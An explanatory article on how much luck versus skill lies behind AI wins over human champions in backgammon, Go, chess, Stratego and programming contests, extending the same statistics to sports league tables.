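# Luck and skill when an AI beats people in small contests

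## What a contest between AI and people measures

Researchers have tested artificial intelligence (AI) against people for decades, at first in board games and later in poker, forecasting and other tasks that yield a score. The score depends on the ability of both sides, but also on chance, who the opponents were and the rules. Announcements usually include little more than the score. A few simple calculations help show how much of a result is due to ability.

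On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, the backgammon program BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa of Italy, by 7 points to 1. In backgammon, two players roll dice to race 15 pieces each around and off a board, and a player can send a lone enemy piece back to the start. Either player may also offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or concede the game. The program's author, Hans Berliner of Carnegie-Mellon University, published two accounts of the match that are unusually frank about how his program won.

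### The dice and the moves

The match lasted only five games. BKG won four, and doubling raised its score to 7 points. At least two of the four wins owed a lot to the dice. In the third game, BKG accepted a double that the watching experts thought it should have declined. Villa was on his way to winning until a series of bad rolls forced him to leave pieces exposed, and BKG hit one and went on to win. In the fifth game, BKG had fallen behind in the race. *Computer Backgammon* (Berliner, 1980) reports that over the next 12 turns for each side, BKG rolled 31 more pips than Villa (a pip is one step along the board). This raised its chance of winning to only about 20%. It then rolled a double six, took off its last four pieces and won the match.

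When each side rolls 12 times, a given side gets an advantage of 31 pips or more about 7% of the time. Berliner gives the standard deviation of a single roll, the typical distance of a result from the average, as 4.3 pips. For independent rolls, the standard deviation of a total grows with the square root of the number of rolls, so for the difference between two totals of 12 rolls it is 4.3 × √24, or about 21 pips. The program's 31-pip advantage was therefore about 1.5 standard deviations. It was probably less unusual than the 7% figure suggests, because Berliner chose this stretch after seeing the game, and most long games contain some stretch in which one side gets better rolls. The double six at the end was a 1-in-36 roll.

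The program won the match, but its moves suggest that Villa was the better player. In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980), Berliner had the program choose a move in each of the 80 positions where Villa had a real choice. It agreed with him 51 times. Of the 29 disagreements, Berliner judged the program's move clearly better once and clearly worse seven times, and he didn't think he was a strong enough player to judge the other 21. In its own games BKG missed the best play in 8 of 73 unforced situations, though only one of those mistakes caused it any trouble. Villa also made a mistake when he declined a double in the second game. *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ* (Bishop, 1979) reports that Berliner checked the position afterwards and found that Villa should have played on. Berliner still concluded that Villa was "certainly the better player". Berliner was only an intermediate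 player, so his judgment of a champion's moves is weak evidence, but he reached this conclusion even though he had reason to favor his own program.

### Skill, luck and conditions

Skill, in what follows, is the average result a competitor would get if the contest were repeated very many times against stated opponents under stated rules. Luck is the difference between the result observed and that long-run average. So, by definition:

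observed result = skill under the given conditions + luck

The match allows a rough attempt at filling this in. BKG finished 6 points ahead over five games, or +1.2 points per game. For its skill there is an estimate by Bill Robertie, a former world champion, which Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, passes on: against world-class players BKG would have scored between −0.3 and −0.4 points per game. Taking −0.35, luck comes to 1.2 + 0.35 = 1.55 points per game, or nearly 8 points over the match. That is more than the whole margin of victory. The sum leans on one expert's estimate, and it ignores the way a match score changes doubling decisions, so only its sign and rough size deserve trust. Luck in this sense also covers more than dice. If Villa would normally have judged that double in the second game correctly, his lapse was part of the program's luck too. (Software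 such as GNU Backgammon's *Luck analysis* now scores the luck in each roll separately.)

Unlike luck with the dice, playing conditions shift the long-run average. Villa played at 11 p.m. on the last day of the tournament, a day after winning his title, against a remote-controlled robot that had earlier got tangled in a stage curtain. Players knew the weak backgammon machines then on sale and assumed this one was little better. If Villa took the match lightly, a thousand games played with the same carelessness would have averaged out the dice but still overrated the program.

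Match length also affects the odds. Berliner thought a good intermediate player would have about a 1/3 chance of beating a world-class player in a match to 7 points, and a much smaller chance in a match to 25. The bookmakers gave the program a similar chance. They offered odds of 3 to 2 for a bet on the machine, which corresponds to a probability of 2/5, and 1 to 2 for a bet on Villa, which corresponds to 2/3. These probabilities add up to 107% because they include the bookmakers' margin. Scaling them to total 100% gives the machine a 37.5% chance.

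The human final went to 25 points, which gave Villa time to come back after falling behind. His opponent, Jeff Westheimer, led 15–5 after 12 games (Robertie, 1980, *1979 Monte Carlo World Championship*), so Westheimer must have reached 7 points first. On the same run of play, a final to 7 points would have made Westheimer the champion, and BKG would have played someone other than Villa.

### Four claims

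Announcements of an AI win tend to run together four claims:

- The AI did this once.
- It is better than this opponent.
- It is better on average than a stated group of people.
- No person can beat it.

BKG's win established that a program had beaten a reigning world champion in a match to 7 points. One verified win is enough to support that claim, however lucky the program was, because the claim is about a single event. The tournament director had appointed an assistant to roll the program's dice so that spectators would trust the rolls.

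BKG was a better player than Villa if it would have outscored him on average over many games. The five games they played are a small sample. Berliner's analysis of the moves and Robertie's later estimate both favor Villa.

Showing how a program compares with a group of people requires naming the group and having results against a fair sample of it. Journalists who tried the program in the week before the match lost about 80% of their contests. An earlier version, BKG 9.7, entered a tournament of intermediate players in California that May, won two matches and lost the third. So BKG was probably better than the average journalist and roughly level with decent club players, while Robertie's figure puts it below the world-class group. Beating Villa adds little to this comparison because one champion on one night is too small a sample.

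Almost anyone can win a dice game once, so the claim that no person can beat the program should mean that no person would come out ahead in the long run. One counterexample refutes this claim, and no list of victories can prove it outright, because someone who could beat the program in the long run may not have played it yet. BKG had counterexamples in its own laboratory. Berliner told Bishop that he was still "just a little bit better" than the program, and his colleague Charles Leiserson said, in a press report that Afflictor reproduces, that he could beat it more than half the time.

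Even so, one claim soon turned into the other. Jeremy Bernstein wrote in the New Yorker in 1981 that backgammon now had "in effect, a machine world champion" (reprinted in Afflictor's *Backgammon Is Now The First Board Or Card Game With, In Effect*). He also gave the score as seven games to one, when it was seven points to one, or four games to one.

### Putting numbers on chance

Bernstein's slip matters more than it seems to because it changes the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the competitors were equal. Five games between equals can go 2⁵ = 32 ways, all equally likely. The program wins exactly four games in five of these and all five games in one, so the probability of four or more wins is 6/32, or 19%. For seven or more wins out of eight, it is 9/256, or 3.5%. (Counting equally lopsided results for either side doubles both figures.) The real score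 would therefore not be surprising between equals, though the one Bernstein gave would be moderately so.

People often misread p-values. The 19% was calculated by assuming that BKG and Villa were equal, so it is not the probability that they were. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that a p-value tests every assumption behind it, including the assumption that nobody chose the result because it looked impressive. A small p-value may mean that the players differ or that somebody reported the best of several matches, and a large one doesn't show that the players are equal.

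The standard error is the typical distance of an average from its long-run value, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent trials. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the average between equal players is 0.5 and every result lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√5 = 0.22 after five games and 0.5/√100 = 0.05 after a hundred. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

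The standard error can be used to calculate a 95% confidence interval. If the contest were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For reasonably large samples, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed average. If a program wins 60 games out of 100, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, and the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. This formula doesn't work for five games, so an exact method is better. The lower limit is the win rate at which four or more wins would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer would. For BKG, which won four games out of five, these limits are 28% and 99.5%. The result is therefore consistent with a program much weaker than Villa and with one that would almost never lose to him.

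Longer tests against people can also leave a program's strength uncertain, especially when games are worth different numbers of points. Tesauro's program TD-Gammon, which taught itself backgammon by playing against itself, lost a 40-game session against Robertie by one point, an average of −0.025 points per game. If the standard deviation of one game with doubling is roughly 3 points, the standard error is 3/√40 = 0.47 points per game, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.95 to +0.90. Robertie's estimate for BKG, a clearly weaker program, is well inside this interval. The case for TD-Gammon's strength rested more on experts' analysis of its moves than on that score.

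Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Berliner called a 60% edge "quite extreme" for backgammon. Suppose a program truly wins 60% of its games, and a difference counts as detected when the two-sided p-value is below 5%. In ten games, detection requires at least nine wins, which this program would get about 5% of the time. In a hundred games, it requires at least 61 wins, which the program would get only 46% of the time.

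### Ratings and forecast scores

Competitors who meet many different opponents need a common scale. The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns a rating lead of d points into an expected score, counting a draw as half a win:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.562) = 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. Solving the formula for the lead gives d = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)), so a 60% score corresponds to a lead of 70 points. BKG's four wins out of five correspond to a lead of 241 points, but the confidence interval extends from 161 points behind Villa to more than 900 ahead.

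*Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2023) lists the chess program Stockfish 16 at 3544 and Magnus Carlsen as the only person rated above 2800. Against a player rated exactly 2800, the formula gives the program an expected score of 98.6%. This assumes the two ratings are on the same scale, which only games between people and programs can establish. The formula also needs checking against the results of games between people. According to *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (FIDE, 2025), game results had stopped matching the tables of FIDE, the international chess federation, which compressed its ratings in March 2024 to bring the two back into line.

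Elo's formula is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one number for strength and calculates win probabilities from the differences. In the model's usual units, a difference of x gives odds of eˣ to 1. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Each pair has odds of 1.5 to 1, so the model gives A odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 against C, or a 69% chance of winning, even if those two have never met. This makes a large field easy to rank, but it assumes that one number is enough to describe each competitor. The model cannot represent a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the top-rated program may still have an opponent who beats it. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) adds a separate luck term to the model, which lets weak competitors occasionally beat strong ones, and reports little sign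 of it in sports and games. This definition of luck is narrower than the gap between a result and its long-run average, which is present in every short match.

Forecasting contests usually score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast, so lower is better. BKG won its match, so somebody who gave it the bookmakers' 37.5% chance scores (1 − 0.375)² = 0.39, and somebody who gave it 90% scores 0.01. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so his scores for rain or no rain run from 0 to 2 and are twice those of the one-sided version. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, and saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

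Brier wanted a score that gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has a worse expected score of 0.30. The bolder forecast may still score better on any single event. The person who gave BKG a 90% chance scored much better than the bookmakers that night, but was probably the worse forecaster, judging by Berliner's own account of the games.

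## How much one win or one short match proves

People usually have some idea of who is stronger before a match starts, and the result should shift that idea by a definite amount. The likelihood ratio gives the amount. It is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. Take two hypotheses about a program: either it is equal to its opponent and wins each game with probability 1/2, or it is stronger and wins each game with probability p. If it wins one game, the likelihood ratio in favor of "stronger" is

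p ÷ 1/2 = 2p

A program equal to its opponent wins half its games, so one win favors "stronger" over "equal" by at most 2 to 1, and only if the stronger program never loses. For a program that wins 60% of its games, the ratio is 1.2 to 1. One win is stronger evidence against the idea that the program is bad, since a program that wins 90% of its games is nine times as likely to win a given game as one that wins 10%.

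Ratios from independent games multiply. After w wins and l losses the ratio is

(2p)ʷ × (2(1 − p))ˡ

Losses can be expensive. If "stronger" means winning 90% of games, each win multiplies the ratio by 1.8 and each loss multiplies it by 0.2, so one loss cancels nearly three wins. The last step is to bring in what people believed beforehand:

odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

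### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, in Seoul, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by 4 games to 1 at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Lee had won 18 world titles, according to Silver and Hassabis (2017) in *AlphaGo Zero*. Go has no dice, and its scoring rules make draws practically impossible.

In games, this is the same score as BKG's against Villa, so the same figures apply: a 19% chance between equals, and an exact 95% interval for the win rate of about 28% to 99.5%. The likelihood ratio against equality depends on how strong AlphaGo is supposed to have been:

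| Supposed win rate | Likelihood ratio against "equal" |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.2⁴ × 0.8 = 1.7 |
| 70% | 1.4⁴ × 0.6 = 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.6⁴ × 0.4 = 2.6 |
| 90% | 1.8⁴ × 0.2 = 2.1 |
| 95% | 1.9⁴ × 0.1 = 1.3 |
| 99% | 1.98⁴ × 0.02 = 0.3 |

The match therefore favors an 80% win rate for AlphaGo over equality by only 2.6 to 1, even though 80% was chosen to fit the result. Somebody who thought the two equally likely beforehand should have ended up giving the 80% win rate a probability of 72%, while somebody who had thought equality ten times as likely should have ended up at 21% (0.26 to 1). The match is even evidence against AlphaGo being nearly unbeatable, because such a program would seldom lose one game in five.

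Another approach is to treat every win rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior) and ask how probable it is that the true rate is above 50%. The programmer Rémi Coulom worked on this question for chess programs. Coulom, in *Likelihood of superiority*, gives a rule for building up the answer one game at a time, like Pascal's triangle. The result equals the chance of getting at most w heads in w + l + 1 tosses of a coin. For 4–1 that means at most four heads in six tosses:

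1 − (6 + 1)/64 = 57/64 = 89%

For a single win it is at most one head in two tosses, or 75%. (For a quick approximation, *Calculating the LOS (likelihood of superiority) from results*, a thread on the same forum, has a formula that amounts to looking up (w − l)/√(w + l) in a table of the normal distribution. It gives 91% for AlphaGo.)

The 89% looks more impressive than the ratio of 2.6, but the question behind it is easier. It is the probability that AlphaGo was stronger rather than weaker, with no weight given to the players being exactly equal. It also depends on the prior. Under the uniform prior, a win rate of 99% is as likely as one of 50%, which is odd for a match between two contenders of about the same reputation. Someone whose earlier beliefs carried the weight of nine wins and nine losses would have moved only to 73%. One game also matters a lot in a match this short. Google's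 *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes the fifth game as close until the very end, with commentators going back and forth about who was ahead. If Lee had won it, the 89% would have been 66%.

DeepMind released its own estimates of AlphaGo's strength soon after the match, and players compared them with the score. Uberdude (2016), a strong British amateur, argued in *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock* that a program rated 4000 should win 95% of its games against Lee at 3500 and take the match 5–0 more than three-quarters of the time, "so it doesn't look 4000". One loss is too little evidence for that conclusion. The probability of a 4–1 score is 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 = 20% if the program wins 95% of its games and 5/32 = 16% if the players are equal, so the score hardly distinguishes a 500-point lead from no lead at all.

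### What settled the question about AlphaGo

In July 2016 the site GoRatings ranked AlphaGo first in the world, ahead of Ke Jie of China, as The Jakarta Post's *AlphaGo now world's No 1 Go player* (2016) reported. The ranking added little evidence of AlphaGo's strength, since AlphaGo had played no public games after March and the ranking was based on results that were already known.

The following winter's games added far more evidence. Between December 29 and January 4, a newer version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against professionals. Those wins favor "wins 90%" over "equal" by a factor of 1.8⁶⁰, more than a million billion, which is enough to outweigh any reasonable prior. The exact interval for the win rate starts at 94%. In May 2017 AlphaGo Master also beat Ke Jie 3–0, but three wins alone can favor a higher win rate over "equal" by a factor of at most 2³ = 8.

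But Master was a different program from the one that beat Lee. For the earlier version, the best evidence is indirect. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) puts it at 3,739 on the Elo scale, well below the 4000 that Uberdude had doubted, and a forum table in *AlphaZero paper published in journal* puts Lee at about 3,600 on what it describes as the same scale. By the Elo formula, a lead of 139 points means an expected score of 69%, and a program that wins 69% of its games scores 4–1 or better about half the time. So the result was about what these ratings predict. But the ratings are weaker confirmation than they look, because only games between people and programs can place both on one scale, and the Lee match was one of very few such events. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned only from games against itself, beat the Lee version 100–0, which shows that Zero was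 much stronger but not how the earlier version compared with Lee.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in New York in May 1997. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, with each draw giving both sides half a point.

Half the games were draws, so suppose that equal players draw half their games and win a quarter each. A game then works like two coin tosses, with half a point for each head, and six games are 12 tosses. Deep Blue's score or better means at least seven heads:

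1,586/4,096 = 39%

The likelihood ratio for Deep Blue's match is even smaller. If the draw rate is the same whether Deep Blue was stronger or the players were equal, the draws cancel and only its two wins and one loss count. The ratio is then highest for a program that wins two-thirds of its decisive games, at (4/3)² × (2/3) = 1.19. A single win with no losses could give a higher ratio than this whole match. With a uniform prior, the probability that Deep Blue was stronger is 69%, and the exact interval for its share of decisive games runs from 9% to 99%.

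It seems wrong that three draws between Deep Blue and the world champion count for nothing. As Coulom explains, a draw pulls the estimated ratings together and narrows the uncertainty around them, and the two effects offset each other. So draws do carry information about how large the gap is, but almost none about which side is ahead. (Coulom adds that this ignores the advantage of moving first. A draw with the black pieces is slightly good news.)

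World chess titles have changed hands on similarly thin evidence. Max Euwe took the championship from Alexander Alekhine in 1935 by 15.5 to 14.5. Wilson (2013), in *Are the chess World Champions just lucky?*, simulated matches between equal players under the same rules, and one player or the other won by at least that margin 88.3% of the time. The chance that a particular player would do so was about 44%.

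As with BKG, the games are better evidence than the score. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat ask whether the computer was now better than the best human player and answer "No, at least not yet". They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. In the second game he resigned a position that analysts soon found to be a draw. He missed at least one win in the fourth, and in the sixth he made a well-known opening mistake on move seven and resigned after 19 moves. If he had found the draw in the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3 and the 69% would have been 50%. But Schaeffer and Plaat also call Deep Blue's play in the second game magnificent, and avoiding blunders is part of a player's skill. Even so, their judgment is better evidence than a one-point margin.

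Kasparov had won the 1996 match 4–2, with three wins, one loss and two draws. Pooling the two matches gives Deep Blue three wins and four losses, and only a 36% probability of being the stronger side. But pooling treats two different machines as one competitor. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that between the matches they more than doubled the number of chess chips, from 216 to 480, and redesigned how the chips evaluated positions, partly in response to problems Kasparov had exposed. Ignoring 1996 would still discard most of what anyone knew about the program, so a fair estimate lies somewhere between 36% and the 69% given by the 1997 match alone.

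While the team prepared for the rematch, a smaller version of Deep Blue won two-game matches against the grandmasters Larry Christiansen and Michael Rohde by 1.5 to 0.5 each. Those wins are mild evidence of the machine's strength. Kasparov asked for ten more games and never got them. Over the next few years, other programs only drew with the best players. Deep Fritz tied 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, and X3D Fritz tied 2–2 with Kasparov in 2003. Chess programs later became far stronger than people, but that is little evidence of whether Deep Blue was better than Kasparov in May 1997.

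### Twenty games

Some recent matches are long and lopsided enough that the score itself is strong evidence of the AI's greater skill. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights one of their own. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20-game match between the program Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4.

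Leaving out the draws, equal players would give a named side at least 15 wins in 16 with probability 17/65,536, or 0.026%. For a program that wins 15 of every 16 decisive games, the likelihood ratio against equality is

1.875¹⁵ × 0.125 ≈ 1,560

Even someone who gave odds of 100 to 1 before the match that Ataraxos was equal to its opponent rather than stronger should now give odds of about 16 to 1 that it is stronger. The exact confidence interval for the share of decisive games it wins runs from 70% to 99.8%, so the match also rules out a small edge.

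Sokota and colleagues warn that the games were "far from independently and identically distributed". Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of his fee. These conditions should have helped him, which makes the result stronger. Even if the 16 decisive games carried only as much information as eight independent ones, the ratio would fall to its square root, about 39, still far higher than AlphaGo's five games could give. At the 2025 world championship, visitors played another 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

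A match in Fog of War chess, a variant in which players can't see most of the enemy's pieces, shows how more games at the same win rate strengthen the evidence. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that the program Obscuro beat the top-ranked player 16–4. Obscuro won 80% of its games, as AlphaGo did, but played four times as many. Its likelihood ratio is therefore AlphaGo's raised to the fourth power, 2.62⁴ ≈ 47, and the confidence interval for its win rate is narrower, from 56% to 94%.

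The paper gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0118, which includes equally lopsided results for either side. The Stratego figure is one-sided, including only wins by the program, so it needs doubling before the two can be compared. Wilson argues for the two-sided version because nobody knows before a match which side will win.

### One problem out of twelve

At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of university students have five hours to write programs that solve a set of problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 final. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that it worked under the students' time limit and that an official judge evaluated its programs. The best human team solved 11 problems. AiNews' *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals* identifies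 that team as St. Petersburg State University.

OpenAI's system solved every problem, so its result differs from the students' only on the one they missed. The other 11 problems are like draws. The margin is therefore only as much evidence of greater skill at such problems as a single win, with a likelihood ratio of at most 2. With a uniform prior, it gives a 75% probability that the system is better. According to the OpenAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the system solved 11 problems on the first attempt and the hardest on its ninth submission. The margin also depended on using two models. GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an experimental model solved the last, so GPT-5 alone would have tied with the students on the number solved.

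The comparison with the rest of the field gives much stronger evidence. *UIUC ICPC Triumphs* (ACM at UIUC, 2025) records that 8 problems were enough for 20th place. OpenAI's system was ahead of that 20th team on four problems and behind on none, which gives a likelihood ratio of up to 2⁴ = 16. With 139 teams in the field, a system no better than a randomly chosen finalist would have had a chance below 1 in 140 of finishing alone at the top.

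So the result is good evidence that the system was better than a typical finalist, but weak evidence that it was better than the best team. Other contests provide some more evidence. At the 2025 informatics olympiad for school pupils, an OpenAI system finished behind five of the 330 human contestants, but the company's AI later beat every person at the AtCoder contest, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports.

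### How many games are enough

Suppose a program truly wins a share p of its games, and the organizers want an 80% chance of detecting that it differs from 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a handbook by the US standards institute, gives a formula for the number of trials. With equality as the starting hypothesis it becomes

N = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

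The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For p = 0.6, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.84 × 0.49 = 1.39, and (1.39/0.1)² is about 194. The handbook also recommends adding 1/(p − 0.5) games, because wins come in whole numbers but the formula treats them as continuous.

| True win rate | Elo lead | Games by the formula | With the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
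| 55% | 35 | 783 | 803 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 | 204 |
| 75% | 191 | 29 | 33 |
| 80% | 241 | 20 | 23 |

The correction is worth having in short matches. An exact calculation for a 75% player gives 71% power with 29 games and 82% with 33. Halving the edge takes about four times as many games. Draws push the numbers up further, since only decisive games count toward them. Wilson uses a draw rate of 66% for modern world championship chess, and at that rate 194 decisive games take about 570 games. No match between a champion and a program has come close to that. (A match that runs until one side has won enough games needs a different calculation.)

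Short matches also go to the weaker side surprisingly often. A player who wins 40% of games takes a best-of-five with probability

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 32%

The same player has a 40% chance of winning a single game and about a 2% chance of winning a best-of-99. *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis* (Martín, Martínez and Buldú, 2026) gives a rule for how quickly the better side's chances improve as a contest gets longer. When the sides are nearly equal, each percentage point of advantage per trial adds about √(2N/π) percentage points to the chance of winning a contest of N trials. For N = 5 that is 1.8, so a player who is 10 points short of even in each game should win about 50 − 18 = 32% of the time, which agrees with the calculation above.

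In a five-set tennis match of nearly 300 points, a very small edge on each point becomes an edge 13.4 times as large in the match. A player who wins 52.5% of the points wins 80% of the matches. How much a result proves therefore depends on the length of each game as well as the number of games. One game of Go contains well over a hundred decisions, and a small edge in each can add up to a large edge in the game. Win rates of 80% or 90% between top players are therefore more plausible in Go than in a short dice game, and the prior used to interpret a 4–1 score in Go should give them more weight.

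### When games affect each other

These calculations assume that the probabilities are the same in every game and that no game affects the next. Points in tennis nearly meet these assumptions. Martín and colleagues examined almost 97,000 professional matches and found that the winner scored fewer points than the loser in 4.7% of them. That is 16% more often than expected if points were independent, but only 5% more often once the calculation allows for the advantage of serving.

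A weaker player can be more likely to win a short match than to lose it if she adjusts her style to the score. *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (Anselmi and Gaujal, 2026) describes a chess player with two styles. When she attacks, she wins 45% of games and loses 55%. When she defends, she wins 10%, loses 15% and draws 75%. She is the weaker player with either style, but in a two-game match she can attack first, then defend if she is ahead or attack again if she is behind. She wins the match with probability 0.45 × 0.85 = 38% and loses it with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 30%. If her chances of winning and losing each game are closer to equal, this strategy can still work in a match of 32 games, although in the long run the weaker player loses.

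It is less clear that real players gain much this way. Wilson checked modern championship matches in which one player led by at least two points, expecting the leader to play for draws. The draw rate was 67.8%, not significantly higher than in other games.

Unlike a fixed program, people also learn and tire. Kasparov lost the first game in 1996, studied how the machine played, and won three of the next five. In 1997 he wrote that the second game of that year's match "left a scar in my memory" and spoiled his concentration in later games. If so, his defeat in that game partly caused his later results, and the six games are weaker evidence than six independent games would be.

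Playing more games in the same few days doesn't fix this. Suppose two players are equal over a year, but in any given week one of them is in better form and wins 70% of the games. The chance that a given player wins at least four games out of five rises only from 19% to 28%, but the chance of winning at least 16 out of 20, Obscuro's score, rises from 0.6% to 12%. Swings that large are probably rare among top players, but Obscuro's opponent played all 20 games in two days, so one bad spell could have covered the whole match. Under the same assumption, at least 15 wins in 16 decisive games would happen only 1.3% of the time, and Niemeijer had three weeks to recover his form.

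## How much of a final ranking is luck

It is hard to tell how lucky any one competitor in a league table or leaderboard was, but the spread of the scores makes it possible to estimate how much of the whole table is due to luck.

### Splitting the variance

Each score in a table is skill plus luck. The variance of the scores is the square of their standard deviation, and when two unrelated quantities add up, so do their variances. Skill and luck are unrelated by definition, because luck averages zero for strong and weak competitors alike. Therefore:

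observed variance = skill variance + luck variance

The table shows only the observed variance. The luck variance is how much the results would vary if every game in the season were a coin flip, and subtracting it from the observed variance gives the skill variance. Gilbert and Wells describe this method in *Ludometrics* (2018), and Michael Mauboussin used it in a 2012 book to compare professional sports.

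In the 2026 season of Major League Baseball (MLB), 30 teams played 162 games each, except for two teams that lost their last game to rain. The Milwaukee Brewers won the most, 103, and the Colorado Rockies the fewest, 58. The average has to be 81 because every win is another team's loss. The squared distances from 81 add up to about 3,530, which gives:

observed variance = 3,530/30 = 117.7 (standard deviation 10.8 wins)

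luck variance = 162 × 0.5² = 40.5 (standard deviation 6.4 wins)

skill variance = 117.7 − 40.5 = 77.2 (standard deviation 8.8 wins)

luck share = 40.5/117.7 = 34%

This figure is rough because it is based on only 30 teams. If team skills follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the luck share runs from about 19% to 54%. Treating games as coin flips also slightly exaggerates luck, since games between unequal teams are a little more predictable. Gilbert and Wells object that the method mixes up skill with the schedule, because a team that faces strong opponents wins less often. This matters in baseball, where teams play 52 of their 162 games against four division rivals, although skill as defined here is always skill against stated opponents.

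The luck share depends on the length of the season. The skill variance of the win rate is 77.2/162² = 0.00294 however many games the teams play, but the luck variance is 0.25/n after n games. The luck share is therefore

(0.25/n) ÷ (0.25/n + 0.00294) = 85/(85 + n)

After 85 games, luck accounts for half the variance in a baseball table. The same calculation for the 2025–26 season of the National Basketball Association (NBA), where 30 teams played 82 games each, gives an observed variance of 185.3 and a luck variance of 20.5. The formula for luck's share after n games becomes 10.2/(10.2 + n), so in basketball that share falls to half after about ten games.

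| Games per team | Luck share, baseball | Luck share, basketball |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 40 | 68% | 20% |
| 82 | 51% | 11% |
| 162 | 34% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 1% |

A short season can make a league look more unequal than it is. Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues (2012), in *Randomness in Competitions*, report that win rates had a standard deviation of 0.21 in the National Football League (NFL) and 0.084 in baseball from 1901 to 2005. But football teams played only 16 games, so coin flips alone would give a standard deviation of 0.5/√16 = 0.125. Luck therefore made up 0.125²/0.21² = 35% of the variance in football, about the same as in baseball's much longer 2026 season. For 1901 to 2005, baseball's figure was 22%, so luck's share in baseball has grown, probably because the teams have become more equal.

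### Reliability and shrinkage

Reliability is the share of the variation in a table that comes from differences in skill. For the 2026 baseball season, it is 77.2/117.7 = 66%. If the same teams replayed the season with the same skill and fresh luck, the expected correlation between the two tables would also be 0.66.

Shrinkage uses this figure to correct individual scores. Each score moves toward the average in proportion to the luck in the table. For the Brewers:

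- They finished 103 − 81 = 22 wins above the average.
- Of that lead, 0.66 × 22 = 14.4 wins are probably skill.
- Their estimated skill is 81 + 14.4 = 95.4 wins, and the other 7.6 wins were probably luck.

The estimate has a standard deviation of √(77.2 × 0.34) = 5.2 wins, so the Brewers' true level was probably between 85 and 106 wins. The same method shrinks the Los Angeles Dodgers' 100 wins to 93.5. This reduces the Brewers' lead from three wins to two, and the standard deviation of that difference is about 7 wins. Based on this table alone, the chance that the Brewers were the better team is only about 61%.

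Shrinkage estimates how good a team was during the season, but its skill will change before the next one. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, used betting odds to estimate team strengths and found that baseball teams' strengths moved 38% of the way back to the league average between seasons. Applying this to the Brewers gives 81 + 0.62 × 14.4, or about 90 wins in 2027. This calculation therefore predicts a fall from 103 wins to 90, so such a fall would not by itself be a reason to blame the manager.

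### Measurements across games

Lopez and colleagues also asked how often the better of two randomly chosen teams wins when neither plays at home. The median probability was 67% in the NBA, 64% in the NFL, 57% in the National Hockey League and 56% in MLB. They treated betting odds as the true probabilities, after checking them against the results of about 55,000 games.

The difference between 56% and 67% matters a lot in a championship. A team that wins 67% of its games takes a best-of-seven series 83% of the time, while a team that wins 56% takes it 63% of the time. Lopez and colleagues calculated that baseball would need series of about 75 games to match the predictability of the basketball playoffs. A simple check agrees with them, since a 56% team wins a best-of-75 about 85% of the time. (The Brewers won the 2026 World Series 4–1, the same score as AlphaGo's against Lee.)

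Gilbert and Wells measured luck in single games. In their model, each player has a fixed skill, a random fluctuation is added in every game, and the better performance wins. If the variance of the fluctuation is 1, then

luck = 1/(1 + skill variance)

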